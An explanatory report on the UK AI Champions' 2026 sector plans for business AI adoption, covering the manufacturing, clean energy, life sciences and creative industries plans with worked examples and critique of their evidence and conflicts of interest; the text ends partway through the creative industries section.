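# The UK AI Champions' plans for AI adoption by sector

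## What the plans are, who wrote them and when they appeared

In 2026 the UK government published seven plans to speed up businesses' adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), each for one sector of the economy. It had appointed industry figures, called "AI Champions", to promote AI in each sector and write its plan. Six plans came out on 8 June, the day of the government's AI Adoption Summit. They cover advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, digital and technologies, life sciences, and professional and business services. The seventh, for financial services, followed on 14 July.

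Dungey, Yu and four colleagues (2026) published their recommendations in *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* in June. The plans sometimes appear with a November date because the government corrected figures in the creative industries plan on 16 November 2026.

The finance plan came later because the Treasury wanted it for the Mansion House speech, the chancellor's yearly address to the City of London. Reeves promised it for that speech in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, where she also confirmed the June plans. The finance plan was therefore one of the last publications of Keir Starmer's government. Andy Burnham was prime minister by 22 July, when Professional Adviser published *Lucy Rigby re-appointed as City minister in Burnham government* (2026).

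### The aim and the vocabulary

The plans serve the government's ambition to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Ministers stated this ambition in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January. Reeves repeated it at the summit, as did Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, in her foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). None of these statements gave a date or a measure. "Fastest" could mean the highest share of firms using AI or the quickest growth in that share, and a country can lead on one and trail on the other. The government considers Britain's business adoption rate similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, of which only Germany is in the G7.

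In this report, AI adoption means a firm's use of at least one AI technology, however lightly. A company that uses one AI tool to draft its emails is an adopter, and so is a factory where AI adjusts maintenance and energy use while the line is running. Only the factory is an example of AI integration, which means building AI into a firm's core workflows, products or services. The government calls this "deep adoption" and expects most of the economic gain to come from it. Katie Gallagher, the Champion for the digital sector, takes a similar view of her industry. The UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026), a set of official summaries, describes the challenge there as "less about adoption than integration". Britain could in principle win a race judged by the number of adopters even if most of its firms changed very little about how they work.

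Some other terms recur in the plans. Augmentation is the use of AI to help a person do a job, as opposed to automation, in which AI takes over the task. "Pro-worker" describes AI adoption meant to extend what workers can do and improve their jobs, with workers having a say in it. An SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise, with fewer than 250 employees. Gross value added, or GVA, is the value of what a firm or sector produces minus the value of the goods and services used up in producing it, and is the usual measure of a sector's size. *AI Adoption Plan* (Davies, 2026) puts the GVA of the creative industries at nearly £146 billion in 2024, almost 6% of the UK total.

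### Where the Champions came from

Within days of its election in 2024, the Starmer government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a national AI plan. He recommended, among other things, appointing AI Champions in industries that drive growth. The UK government replied on 13 January 2025 with the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in which it agreed to appoint them in "particular sectors" of its coming Industrial Strategy. Clifford also influenced the manufacturing plan. He had urged a "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach for public services, and the manufacturing Champion proposes a pathway of the same name for factories.

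The Industrial Strategy, a ten-year plan to raise business investment, followed in June 2025. It prioritises eight parts of the economy, known as the Industrial Strategy sectors. The separate plan for advanced manufacturing called for a Champion, and the Treasury made the same commitment for finance in a July 2025 strategy.

Chris Dungey became the AI Champion for manufacturing on 1 December 2025 for a twelve-month term, according to the Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre's *New AI champion to drive adoption in UK manufacturing*. The government commissioned the clean energy Champion the same month. Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan started as the finance Champions on 20 January 2026. Dungey had about six months to produce his plan, and Rees and Dhawan had slightly less.

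HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* set Rees and Dhawan's terms to end on 30 September 2026, with no presumption of renewal. The Treasury has since reappointed them, until the end of July 2027 according to Telecompaper's *UK govt extends appointment of Financial Services AI Champions*. Their task has changed from writing the plan to coordinating its implementation.

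### The eight Champions and their employers

| Sector | Champion | Employer or background |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Chris Dungey | Chief technology officer, High Value Manufacturing Catapult |
| Clean energy | Lucy Yu | Centre for Net Zero, a research group that Octopus Energy founded |
| Creative industries | Sally Davies | Managing director, Abbey Road Studios |
| Digital and technologies | Katie Gallagher | Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology firms |
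| Life sciences | Dave Hallett | Exscientia, a company that used AI to design drugs |
| Professional and business services | Shaheen Sayed | Accenture, a consultancy |
| Financial services | Harriet Rees | Group chief information officer, Starling Bank |
| Financial services | Rohit Dhawan | Head of AI and advanced analytics, Lloyds Banking Group |

The government's page for the June plans lists Dungey and colleagues by sector, without their employers. This omission is unfortunate because the employers affect how one reads the recommendations. The government wanted people who had put AI to use in businesses, and such people mostly work for organisations that stand to gain from more AI.

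The manufacturing plan is the clearest case of a plan that could benefit its author's employer. Dungey works for the High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a network of research centres that helps manufacturers try out new technology. His national pilot would use that network, along with existing schemes such as Made Smarter and BridgeAI (HVM Catapult, *National pilot to scale industrial AI adoption and boost manufacturing competitiveness*, 2026). There is a reasonable argument for this, since the centres already have the equipment and contacts, and starting a new institution would take years. But if the government funds the pilot, some of the money would probably pass through Dungey's employer.

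Firms in Gallagher's sector, technology, sell AI as well as use it, and *AI Adoption Plan* (Gallagher, 2026) openly describes wider adoption as a source of demand for UK AI companies. Accenture also has a commercial interest, since it earns fees by helping other companies install new technology. A supplier like Octopus would benefit if AI made the electricity system cheaper to run, and companies in Exscientia's field need the health data and computing power that Hallett wants to open up to researchers.

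Davies's employer, Abbey Road, gains from AI that speeds up its engineers' work but loses if AI-generated music replaces the recording sessions it sells. The "augmentation-first" approach she proposes would suit the studio well. It would also suit most of the musicians and freelancers in her sector, so her employer's interest is not much of a reason to doubt the proposal.

Both finance Champions run technology at banks that would save money and effort if regulators clarified the rules on AI. They are also close to the people who write those rules. Rees co-chairs the Bank of England's AI Taskforce, and she and Dhawan both sit on the AI Consortium, according to the UK government's *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*. The Champion posts are unpaid, and the Treasury's terms require the two to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from any discussion in which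 they have a financial interest. That works for a decision about a single contract, but it is harder to see how it would work for advice on regulating a whole industry, in which any large bank has a stake.

The terms ask the Champions to concentrate on insurance, capital markets, retail investment, and asset management and wholesale services. Oddly, the list omits everyday banking, the business for which Starling is best known. When the appointments were announced, experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government appoints banking tech bosses as AI champions* supported the choice but wanted more than two Champions for the sector. At the same time, MPs were sternly warning about the risks of AI in finance.

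### Why defence has no plan

The eight Champions do not match the eight Industrial Strategy sectors one to one. Finance has two, and defence, which the UK government's *Delivering the UK’s Modern Industrial Strategy Year One* includes among the eight, has no Champion among the authors and no plan in the set. In January 2026 the government nonetheless wrote of eight priority sectors "backed by 8 AI Sector Champions", suggesting one for each sector.

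The government did not explain the lack of a defence plan in its June response. *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, found no evidence that one was on its way and linked this to delay and uncertainty over the Defence Investment Plan, the government's programme of military spending. The link is plausible, since an adoption plan for defence firms would depend heavily on what the armed forces intend to buy, but it is techUK's inference and not an official reason. When Dungey took up his post, before finance had its two champions, AMRC described it as one of eight such roles. Perhaps the government meant to appoint someone for defence and never did.

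### What standing the plans have

The six plans are not binding. In its June response, the UK government called them "independent and not formally part of government strategy". It welcomed them and promised to consider their ideas and draw on them when making policy, which commits it to very little. On the page for the finance plan, Rees and Dhawan's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the government went further and accepted the recommendations addressed to it. Other recommendations are for regulators and the industry, and the government cannot accept those on their behalf. Decisions about legislation, regulatory requirements and supervision remain with the government and the regulators (Business Quarter, *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative*, 2026).

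A manufacturer reading the June announcements might well have wrongly concluded that the pilot had official approval and a budget. HVM Catapult announced Dungey's recommendations by saying that the UK government had "unveiled a new plan", and quoted the head of Siemens in the UK and Ireland welcoming "the Government's AI adoption plan". Reeves told the summit that every industry needed a blueprint and presented the plans as providing one.

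The plans are "independent" in that the recommendations are the Champions' own and ministers need not follow them, but the Champions did not work separately from the state or their employers. Dungey reports to senior leaders at the Catapult and at the Department for Business and Trade, and has a team of Catapult experts and a steering board drawn from government and industry. Rees and Dhawan report to a Treasury minister. They have no secretariat and rely on Treasury officials for support, and the chancellor can dismiss them for misconduct or unfitness. The Catapult also names Make UK, the manufacturers' trade body, as a co-author of Dungey's plan, in a sentence that can be read as including Innovate UK, a state funding agency. The plans are probably best described as advice that industry figures developed with officials.

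### How the Champions prepared the plans

The government says the Champions talked to businesses of all sizes, trade bodies and trade unions, and gathered examples of workers already using AI. Its account does not list the unions or the number of meetings, so an outsider cannot tell how much workers' views counted compared with employers' views.

Yu drew on over 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews with experts. For the digital plan, techUK brought Gallagher together with its member companies and officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It then agreed to work with her on one of her proposals, a library of examples of AI in use. techUK has also formed a coalition of trade bodies to hold the government to account for delivery. Rees and Dhawan consulted financial firms and worked with the government and regulators to identify what was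 holding adoption back.

The plans differ a good deal in how finished they are. The official summaries give the fullest count of evidence for Yu's plan, but it is only an interim document. It comes from a wider review of AI in the electricity networks that was still under way in June, with final recommendations due in the summer. Sayed's is a "workplan" with four priorities. One of the activities under them is to ask SMEs in five regions what stops them from adopting AI, although one might expect that research to come before a plan.

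The others are closer to ordinary policy reports. Gallagher proposes three actions, Dungey proposes five interventions around his national pilot, and Rees and Dhawan make ten recommendations. Davies makes eight, the last of which is to review and update her plan as the technology changes. Hallett groups his proposals under the use of AI in research, its effect on the workforce, and the benefits to patients and the public.

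## The plans for manufacturing, clean energy and life sciences

Chris Dungey, Lucy Yu and Dave Hallett wrote about sectors where AI affects machines, power lines and patients. Mistakes there can be expensive or dangerous, so companies and regulators want a lot of evidence before they rely on a new system. Dungey and Yu both describe trials of AI that never lead to everyday use. Hallett's sector, life sciences, is at an earlier stage, since drugs developed with AI are only now being tested in people.

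### Manufacturing

British manufacturers have been slow to use AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control machines on the factory floor. In *AI Adoption Plan*, Dungey (2026) argues that companies do try AI, but too many promising projects never get beyond a small-scale pilot. He does not blame the technology for the slow uptake.

Old equipment makes AI harder to adopt in manufacturing. Factories keep expensive machines for a long time, and some produce no digital records. Others store their records in separate systems that do not work together. A model that predicts breakdowns usually has to learn from records of earlier ones, so a firm may spend months collecting data before it can train the model.

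Safety is also a concern, because a system that adjusts a furnace can ruin a batch or injure someone, whereas an office worker can ignore a chatbot's bad suggestion. The system also has to work on every shift, alongside existing machines and their operators, and managers cannot learn much about that from a laboratory demonstration. Many firms have nowhere they trust to test such a system under realistic conditions.

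A firm pays for sensors, software and training upfront, but the returns are uncertain and slow to arrive. A large company can absorb a failed project more easily than a small one. Dungey adds that manufacturers, especially SMEs, struggle to navigate the public schemes that might help them.

His answer is a pathway of three steps: Scan, Pilot, Scale. A firm first looks for a use of AI that is worth the trouble and checks whether it is ready. It then tests the system in realistic conditions, with public money covering part of the cost. If the results are good, it extends the system across its factories and suppliers. Dungey proposes five interventions to support this:

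- an "AI front door", a single national contact point where manufacturers could get advice, draft a first business case and find funding
- training for managers, engineers and operators throughout the pathway
- places to test AI for safety and reliability, with trustworthy factory data to test it on
- a fast track for SMEs, with standard, proven systems that cost less than custom work
- AI lighthouse sites, which are factories that would use AI at full scale in production and share what they learned.

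#### An illustration: one small firm on the pathway

In an invented example, a firm with 60 employees makes metal valves. It throws away faulty parts worth £150,000 a year, often because nobody noticed that a cutting tool had worn down.

The owner contacts the front door, and an adviser suggests a system that detects tool wear from vibration. Only three of the firm's twelve machines record vibration, so the others need sensors. Equipping the whole factory would cost £40,000, plus £10,000 a year for software. The owner has no way of knowing whether the system would cut waste by closer to a third or a tenth. If it cuts waste by a third, the firm saves £50,000 a year, or £40,000 after paying for the software, and recovers its investment in one year. If it cuts waste by a tenth, the firm saves £15,000 a year, or £5,000 after paying for the software, and takes eight years to recover its investment.

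So the firm runs a pilot, starting at a regional testbed, where engineers check that the system can recognise a worn tool. The firm then installs it on one machine, with a public grant towards the cost. For the first few weeks the system only gives warnings, and the operator decides whether to change the tool. During that time the owner finds out how often the warnings are wrong, and the operator learns when to trust them.

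Suppose waste on that machine falls by a quarter. If waste fell as much on the other machines, the firm would recover its money in about a year and a half, soon enough for the owner to go ahead. The firm uses the SME fast track to buy a standard version of the system and get help installing it. The owner also visits a lighthouse site to see how a bigger company trained its staff.

That visit might be of limited use, because Dungey wants leading manufacturers to host the lighthouses, and a leading manufacturer probably has newer machines and its own data specialists. The valve maker would learn more from a firm of its own size. Dungey also includes the big manufacturers' supply chains in the lighthouse scheme, which could provide such examples if the small suppliers' results were published alongside their customers'.

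#### The three phases and what they lack

The national programme would grow in three phases, separate from the steps that each firm takes. In the first, government and industry would jointly pay for an early version of the front door, some training, and a few regional pilots, lighthouse projects and testing projects. The second phase would expand what worked best. In the third, the support would become permanent for manufacturing across the country.

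Dungey wants the phases "stage-gated", so the programme would move to the next phase only if the evidence justified it. He would look for higher productivity, operational benefits, effects on the workforce, private investment and signs that other firms could copy the results. This is a sensible way to spend public money on something unproven. But he does not say how big a productivity gain would be enough, or who would decide. His employer, the Catapult, would presumably want a second phase, so somebody else should judge the results.

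Dungey's list of first-phase activities does not mention the SME fast track, and he puts wider support for SMEs in the second phase. A small firm like the valve maker that finished a successful pilot early might therefore have to wait while officials assessed the whole programme, or pay for the rest of the work itself.

Ministers would have to provide the public money, and manufacturers would have to match it. Much of the work would fall to the Catapult, Innovate UK and schemes such as Made Smarter, whose results Dungey takes as proof that practical support works. He would also adapt existing training programmes and apprenticeships to factories. The web version of his plan contains no budget, start date or target for the number of firms. The front door would probably be the easiest part to start with, because it would mainly direct firms to existing help.

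### Clean energy

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment. This was simpler when a handful of large coal-fired stations supplied much of the power. Renewables provided 52.1% of Britain's electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), and the output of wind and solar farms changes with the weather. Demand is also changing as households install batteries, heat pumps and car chargers. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the grid, issued over 200,000 balancing instructions by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2023, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

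In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) found that companies already use AI to operate the grid, maintain its equipment, plan its expansion and run electricity markets. For example, a network company can use AI to find equipment that is likely to fail, so it can repair that equipment first. techUK considers the most mature uses to be forecasting and getting more out of existing equipment.

Passing clouds can cut solar output quickly, so NESO pays for reserve, backup capacity kept ready in case the forecast is wrong. Open Climate Fix, a British start-up, halved the errors in NESO's solar forecasts by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings of solar output. NESO now needs less reserve. This saves it £30 million a year, according to Xinhua, which took the figure from Yu's later review.

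Yu's more ambitious ideas include using AI to manage the batteries, heating and cars of a whole neighbourhood as a "virtual power plant", which would store or release electricity as the grid needed it. She would also like to train a system on real grid operations and on simulations of rare emergencies, such as the power cut in Spain and Portugal, to create the "world's most experienced control room operator".

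#### Running the grid by risk

Yu's work centres on moving from fixed safety rules to what she calls probabilistic management. Grid operators currently prepare for predefined worst cases. Under Yu's approach, they would continually estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, and adjust the safety margin accordingly.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a power line could carry more electricity, but a fixed rule makes operators limit the flow in all weather in case a neighbouring line fails. The limit costs £20,000 an hour, because a wind farm switches off and a gas plant elsewhere replaces its output. A failure without the limit would cost £10 million. On a calm day the chance of failure in any hour is 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss from lifting the limit is £100 an hour, far less than the £20,000 saved. In a storm the chance rises to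 1 in 200 and the expected loss to £50,000 an hour, so the limit is worth keeping.

The savings could be large, since calm hours are much more common than storms. But the probabilities are hard to estimate, because operators have few past cases of serious failure and several things can go wrong at once for the same reason. If the true chance of failure on the calm day were 1 in 400, lifting the limit would be a mistake. Yu's interest in simulating emergencies therefore makes sense, although a simulation can only include the kinds of failure its designers thought of.

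Yu also expects more local decision-making, and automatic control of some grid functions within set limits. She acknowledges that these changes are "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". They also depend on one another, because better forecasts are of little use if operators cannot act on them, and local control can make things worse if nobody can see what is happening on the wider network.

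#### The four barriers

The first barrier on Yu's list is data. Useful information often exists, but it belongs to different companies, follows different standards or arrives too late for the control room. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, might fill some gaps if the industry could agree on how to check their quality. In *Data for AI in the energy system* (2026), a call for evidence that closed on 24 April, the UK government asked companies which datasets they needed. Six months later, BusinessGreen's *Energy industry warns grid is running on 'coal-age data'* (2026) covered an open letter in which the industry urged ministers to open up priority datasets and argued that this could cut bills.

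Incentives may be harder to fix. A network company that installs AI bears the cost and the risk, while much of the benefit may go to other companies and to customers. It makes sense for such a company to run a trial, especially with innovation funding, but go no further. The solar forecasts avoided this problem because NESO both used them and saved on its own reserve costs. Where one organisation bears the costs and others get the savings, Ofgem, the energy regulator, may need to change what it rewards companies for doing, because better software will not be enough.

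Yu's third barrier is uncertainty about safety and responsibility. Companies do not know what tests an AI system should pass or who is responsible for its mistakes, so they tend to avoid the risk even when the technology works. Ofgem has proposed good-practice guidance on this in its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, and it is developing a technical sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out AI.

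The last barrier combines a shortage of skills with institutions and markets that date from a more centralised grid. In September the government published a list of six barriers, mostly Yu's list in finer detail. It separates security from regulation and adds the difficulty of connecting AI to old computer systems.

#### What the interim plan rests on

Besides her roundtables and interviews, Yu ran two surveys, one of technology providers and research organisations and the other of utilities and network companies.

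This method is a reasonable way to learn what people in the industry think is holding AI back. It is less suited to measuring how common AI is, because companies that sell or already use it probably had more reason to reply, so Yu is right not to give percentages. She did not survey households, although some of her ideas depend on households letting software control their heating and cars.

#### The review and the missing strategy

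The full review was due in the summer and came out on 8 September 2026. In *AI deployment in electricity networks*, Yu makes recommendations in four areas: moving the grid to risk-based operation and planning, making sure consumers benefit from flexible electricity use, setting rules for more autonomous systems, and spreading AI tools that already work.

Yu wants continuous risk assessment to guide grid operations by 2035 and grid planning by 2036, Xinhua reports. She also recommends a national centre to test AI tools and help introduce them across the network, which could help with the stalled trials. In her foreword she tells readers to "prepare for a decade of delivery", although she thinks much of the work should start at once.

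The government has not published its strategy. In the spring, techUK's *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the expected date. In June the government promised to publish the strategy before the end of the year. On the day Yu's review came out, Martin McCluskey, the minister responsible, said it would follow "next year" (McCluskey, in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*). That day the government instead published a discussion paper, the *Vision*, with a call for evidence that ran until 6 November.

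The delayed strategy is to be the government's main reply to Yu. It should also set out any changes to funding, legislation or regulation, some of which NESO and the network companies would need before they could run the grid differently. Until the government publishes it, the 2035 and 2036 dates are Yu's recommendations, not government targets. Her interim plan contains no costs.

McCluskey told his audience that the word "could" was "doing a lot of heavy lifting" in claims about AI and energy, and he pointed out that hostile states already target energy infrastructure. The UK government also worries that a control room operator might be legally responsible for decisions that an AI system makes too fast for anyone to check. A system that favours homes with smart meters and batteries could unintentionally leave other areas worse off. The government is considering precautions such as shadow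 operation, in which an AI system makes recommendations for a time while people continue to run the grid.

### Life sciences

Hallett writes with more urgency than the other two. He warns that if Britain hesitates, China and a few other places will "eat our lunch". But his *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) also acknowledges that nobody has yet brought to market a drug for which AI suggested the mechanism, designed the molecule and improved the trials. It adds that nobody knows whether drugs developed with AI succeed more often in patients. Hallett thinks a higher success rate would change the economics of research more than anything else.

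He proposes six interventions. One would protect workers through agreements between employers and unions, and through a rule that people make the final decisions. The others deal with animal testing, NHS data, computing power, training and office software.

#### Animal testing

The government wants AI to help researchers produce drugs that are ready for trials within 100 days by 2030. Hallett points out that designing drugs faster could simply shift the delay to safety testing. Before a company gives a new drug to people, regulators generally require safety tests in two animal species, one of them a rodent, and those tests would take as long as before.

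He would like to replace many of them with tests on human cells. Researchers can grow cells into small three-dimensional versions of organs, or place them in an organ-on-a-chip, a device that imitates an organ. Hallett wants leading institutes such as the Francis Crick Institute and the Wellcome Sanger Institute to pool their results. The Alan Turing Institute would then use AI to combine the results into a "Virtual Human", a computer model that predicts how a drug would affect the body.

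Researchers would have to show that such predictions were reliable, for instance by testing them on drugs whose effects in people are already known. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would then have to accept the evidence as enough for a first trial in humans. Hallett acknowledges that the two-species requirement comes from international rules. Even if the MHRA agreed to drop it, a company that wanted to run trials or sell its drug abroad might still have to do the animal tests.

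He hopes for "potentially significant reductions" in animal use within five years. The deadline is useful, but he gives no percentage, so nobody could tell whether the country had achieved the reductions he hopes for.

#### How a model can learn from records that stay put

Hallett's proposal for NHS data is the most important of the six, because much of the rest of his plan depends on it. The NHS has detailed records of tens of millions of people, but they are scattered and hard for researchers to use. Hallett wants a national network of "federated" trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers can analyse such records without taking copies away. Federation would let researchers train a model on records in many places without first bringing them together.

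He does not explain the mechanics. The usual method is federated learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers send a copy of their model to each secure environment. The model might, for example, predict how quickly a patient's kidney disease will get worse.
2. Computers in each environment train that copy on the local records. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions.
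3. Each environment sends back the new weights. The patients' records stay where they are.
4. A central computer averages the weights, counting places with more patients more heavily, and sends out the improved model. The process repeats until the model stops getting better.

Suppose training at a hospital with 6,000 patients gives a particular weight the value 0.30, and training at a hospital with 2,000 patients gives it the value 0.50. The combined value is (6,000 × 0.30 + 2,000 × 0.50) ÷ 8,000, or 0.35. A real model may have millions of weights, each combined in the same way.

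This protects privacy well, though not completely. A model can memorise unusual patients, and a skilled attacker can sometimes work out from the weights whether a person's record was in the training data. Operators can reduce the risk by checking what leaves each environment or by adding small random changes to the weights, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The hospitals also have to record data in the same way. If they measure kidney function differently, for example, the averaged model may be useless. Hallett names inconsistent data as a major obstacle.

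The Health Data Research Service, a new single point of access to health data, is the organisation best placed to build the network. The government and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, are backing it with up to £600 million. Its new leaders have yet to settle its exact scope, and Hallett expects it to take "considerable time" to make much difference. He does not say how much of the money the federated network would need.

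#### Public trust

Hallett names two recent events that could turn the public against projects like this. One is a leak of data from UK Biobank, a research database with health and genetic information on 500,000 volunteers. The other is the dispute over the NHS's contract with Palantir, an American data company.

Hallett's network would make leaks much less likely, because researchers would never receive copies of the records. But many people who object to Palantir's contract care about which companies work with NHS data and who profits, and storing the records securely does not settle that. Those questions would keep coming up, because Hallett wants health data to attract global drug companies to Britain.

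He also wants AI to search NHS databases for patients who might suit a clinical trial, under "strict privacy and consent frameworks" that he does not describe. He does not say whether patients could refuse such searches, or who would contact them about a trial. Hallett considers public engagement essential, but he relies on consultation that the Health Data Research Service has already begun and proposes nothing new. This seems to be the weakest part of the plan, because so much of it depends on patients' records.

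#### The boldest claims

Hallett says the network could shorten Phase II trials by 30%. These trials are the first proper test of whether a drug works, usually in a fairly small group of patients. The saving would come from "digital twins", computer estimates of how each patient would have fared without the drug. With good estimates, a trial needs fewer control patients, who do not receive the new treatment.

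Hallett gives no source or calculation for the 30%. A hypothetical trial that recruits 200 patients at ten a month, half of them for the control group, and follows each for a year would take 32 months. If digital twins replaced half the control group, recruitment would end five months sooner and the trial would be 16% shorter. To reach 30% this way alone, the researchers would have to replace almost the entire control group, which regulators would probably be reluctant to accept.

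Faster recruitment could make up the difference. If AI also found suitable patients in NHS records and the trial recruited 15 people a month, it would take 22 months, a saving of 31%. The figure is possible for some trials, but only if both ideas work well. It would not be possible for trials that spend most of their time waiting for patients' outcomes, and digital twins would save no time in a trial without a control group.

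The claim about diagnosis is weaker. Hallett predicts that AI in a future NHS will help doctors spot early tumours and heart risks with "near-perfect accuracy years before symptoms appear", but he cites no study for this. The references in his plan support only official survey figures and economic estimates. He mentions that Moorfields Eye Hospital has used AI on eye measurements to look for early signs of Parkinson's and other diseases, but he gives no accuracy figure.

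Even a very accurate test can produce many false alarms when a disease is rare. Suppose 10,000 people without symptoms take a test and 50 of them have the disease. A test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, would find nearly all 50. It would also flag about 100 healthy people, so about two out of three positive results would be wrong. Those healthy people would face further tests and worry. An AI tool could still be well worth using, but the NHS would need to know its false alarm rate, which the description "near-perfect" does not give. Hallett also predicts treatments with "zero side effects", which is hard to believe.

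He presents his estimate for the stage before trials more cautiously, writing that "early modelling" suggests AI could save at least 25–50% of the time and cost of research up to that point. He does not name the model. Those savings would not show that the resulting drugs work.

#### Computing power, training and office tools

Britain has two new AI supercomputers for research, Isambard-AI and Dawn, but demand exceeds supply and small companies can wait a long time for access. Hallett wants the government to complete a service designed for biological AI models, with subsidised, ready-to-use computing for start-ups. He hopes this would keep future companies like Exscientia, the company he comes from, in Britain. This is plausible, but start-ups also choose a location for its investors and staff, and cheap computing would not make up for a lack of usable health data.

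People who understand both biology and AI are scarce. Hallett also sees a "missing middle" of engineers and data specialists who can build and maintain systems. Much of the existing training consists of long degrees, which don't suit mid-career laboratory technicians or small companies that cannot spare staff. He proposes three levels of funded, union-approved training: basic AI literacy for everyone, practical skills for people who work with AI in trials or manufacturing, and advanced courses for those moving into oversight and auditing. For example, a technician might learn to manage a laboratory robot instead of losing work to it.

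Hallett's last intervention is for life sciences companies to hear more about ordinary software that can draft staff reviews or search a firm's internal documents. These tools need no NHS data or supercomputer, and a company could start using them within weeks. The proposal is modest, to "keep these simple tools in conversations" with companies, and hardly needs a government plan. This is adoption only in the light sense, because a drug company could do all of it without changing how it finds drugs.

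Most of the other interventions would need several organisations to act together, and few have any money or deadline attached.

| Intervention | Who would have to act | Cost, date or target |
|---|---|---|
| Less animal testing | Government, research institutes, the MHRA and, for the two-species requirement, international regulators | Five years, but no percentage and no budget for the new consortium |
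| Federated access to NHS data | The Health Data Research Service and the NHS | Up to £600 million for the service as a whole; no separate budget or start date for the network |
| Computing for start-ups | Government | No budget, capacity or completion date |
| Three levels of training | Employers, unions, training providers and universities | No budget, source of funding or number of trainees |
| Simple office tools | Individual companies | None |

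## The plans for the creative industries and the digital sector

People in the creative industries and the technology sector already do much of their work on computers, so their employers can try AI without fitting sensors or running safety trials. Firms in both sectors use AI more than the average British business. Sally Davies and Katie Gallagher therefore spend less effort persuading firms to start using it and more advising them on how to use it. Davies writes for people who fear that AI will replace what they make, while Gallagher writes for companies that often sell AI.

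### Creative industries

#### Augmentation first

Davies wants AI to support creative workers and give them more time for the parts of the job that need a person. She calls this "augmentation first". Her first recommendation is that government and industry publish a statement of this principle, designed with creative workers and trade unions. The statement would support human control over creative work, encourage good practice before a company introduces AI on a large scale, and link adoption to training and help for workers whose jobs change.

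She does not say who would sign the statement, or what would happen to a company that signed it and then replaced its illustrators. A voluntary statement might still help a union, which could quote it to an employer in negotiations. It would have little effect on clients, who decide how much human work they are willing to pay for.

A harder problem is that the same tool can augment one person's job and automate another's. For example, the visual effects company Framestore uses AI for rotoscoping so that its staff can do more creative work. Rotoscoping means tracing around a moving figure frame by frame so that an artist can put it in a different scene. Studios often give this task to new recruits, who learn the trade by doing it, and Davies knows that AI could weaken such routes into the industry. A studio could use the time saved to make better films with the same staff, or the same films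 with fewer people. A useful statement would have to address that choice, and agreeing on the wording with employers would probably be difficult.

#### The eight recommendations

Besides the statement, Davies makes only one recommendation on trust and rights, which is that the government keep developing a "responsible AI framework". This would let businesses find out how a tool's maker trained it, whether they can sell what the tool produces, and when they should tell clients or audiences about their use of AI. She proposes no new law for this and relies instead on copyright work that the government had already announced in March.

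Three recommendations cover guidance and skills. Davies will host breakfast roundtables at Abbey Road, run quarterly roadshows around the country and produce short films about how leading artists use technology. She also wants a single AI toolkit for everyone from freelancers to large companies, with template policies, questions to ask suppliers and advice on when not to use AI. Training would cover leaders as well as workers, and unions would have a formal role when employers design it. The sector's many freelancers have no employer to train them and lose a day's income for each day on a course.

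Davies also suggests a directory of trusted tools and support, and is considering whether Abbey Road could help compile it. Because the studio might buy from the companies listed, it would need to publish its selection criteria or let someone else choose the entries.

Public funding often goes towards inventing new technology, so a small firm that only wants to use an existing tool may not qualify. Davies proposes adoption grants, funding for pilots, and vouchers for legal, technical or commercial advice. The grants would cover staff time, training and quality checks as well as subscriptions. She would also set up places to test AI in film, music, fashion and games, and ask "anchor institutions" such as broadcasters, universities and large studios to share their equipment and expertise with smaller firms.

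The vouchers look like the best value of these schemes. Few small studios can afford a lawyer to read the terms of every AI tool, whereas some firms would have paid for a cheap subscription anyway, so a grant for it might change nothing. Davies gives no amounts for any of the schemes. Her last recommendation, a regular review, would at least check whether the support reached freelancers and small firms and whether it was worth the money.

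#### Why AI stays in the back office

Most creative firms start by using AI for tasks such as budgeting, pricing and office administration. The best account of why they often stop there is Vincent, Prince-Hodges and colleagues' *AI & Emerging Technology Adoption in the Cultural and Creative Industries*, a study the culture department commissioned from the industry body Creative UK. The researchers held focus groups with 20 small firms in September 2025. In January 2026 they added two panels of senior technology leaders and interviews with six larger companies that had gone further with AI. Davies's account of the sector closely matches the study's.

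Clients are a large part of the explanation. Some ask for AI because they expect a lower price, while others restrict or ban it in their contracts. A studio usually works for several clients at once and cannot choose one policy for all of them. Suppose a small animation studio makes five films a year, each for a different client, and is considering an AI tool that would save 60 hours per film after time spent correcting its mistakes. The tool costs £6,000 a year, and staff would need 80 hours to learn it. If staff time costs £40 an hour, the studio would save £12,000 in the first year and spend £9,200. But if three of the clients ban the tool, the saving falls to £4,800 and the studio loses money. Clients are unlikely to object, however, if the studio uses AI to work out its budget.

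Copyright adds a risk that a small firm can't easily measure. A studio that uses a generative tool in a finished film may not know what material the developer trained it on, or whether the output resembles someone else's work too closely. If the client later faces a legal claim, it may hold the studio responsible. Many animation firms therefore use AI for early visual ideas but don't include experimental output in the final version.

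Reputation matters because creative firms sell originality. Clients who learn that AI did part of the work may think less of the work or want to pay less, even if they can't see any difference. The larger firms in the study had approval procedures and risk categories to manage this risk. Most of the small ones did not, so they first tried AI where a mistake would stay inside the company. Vincent and colleagues describe this as informal risk management, which seems sensible.

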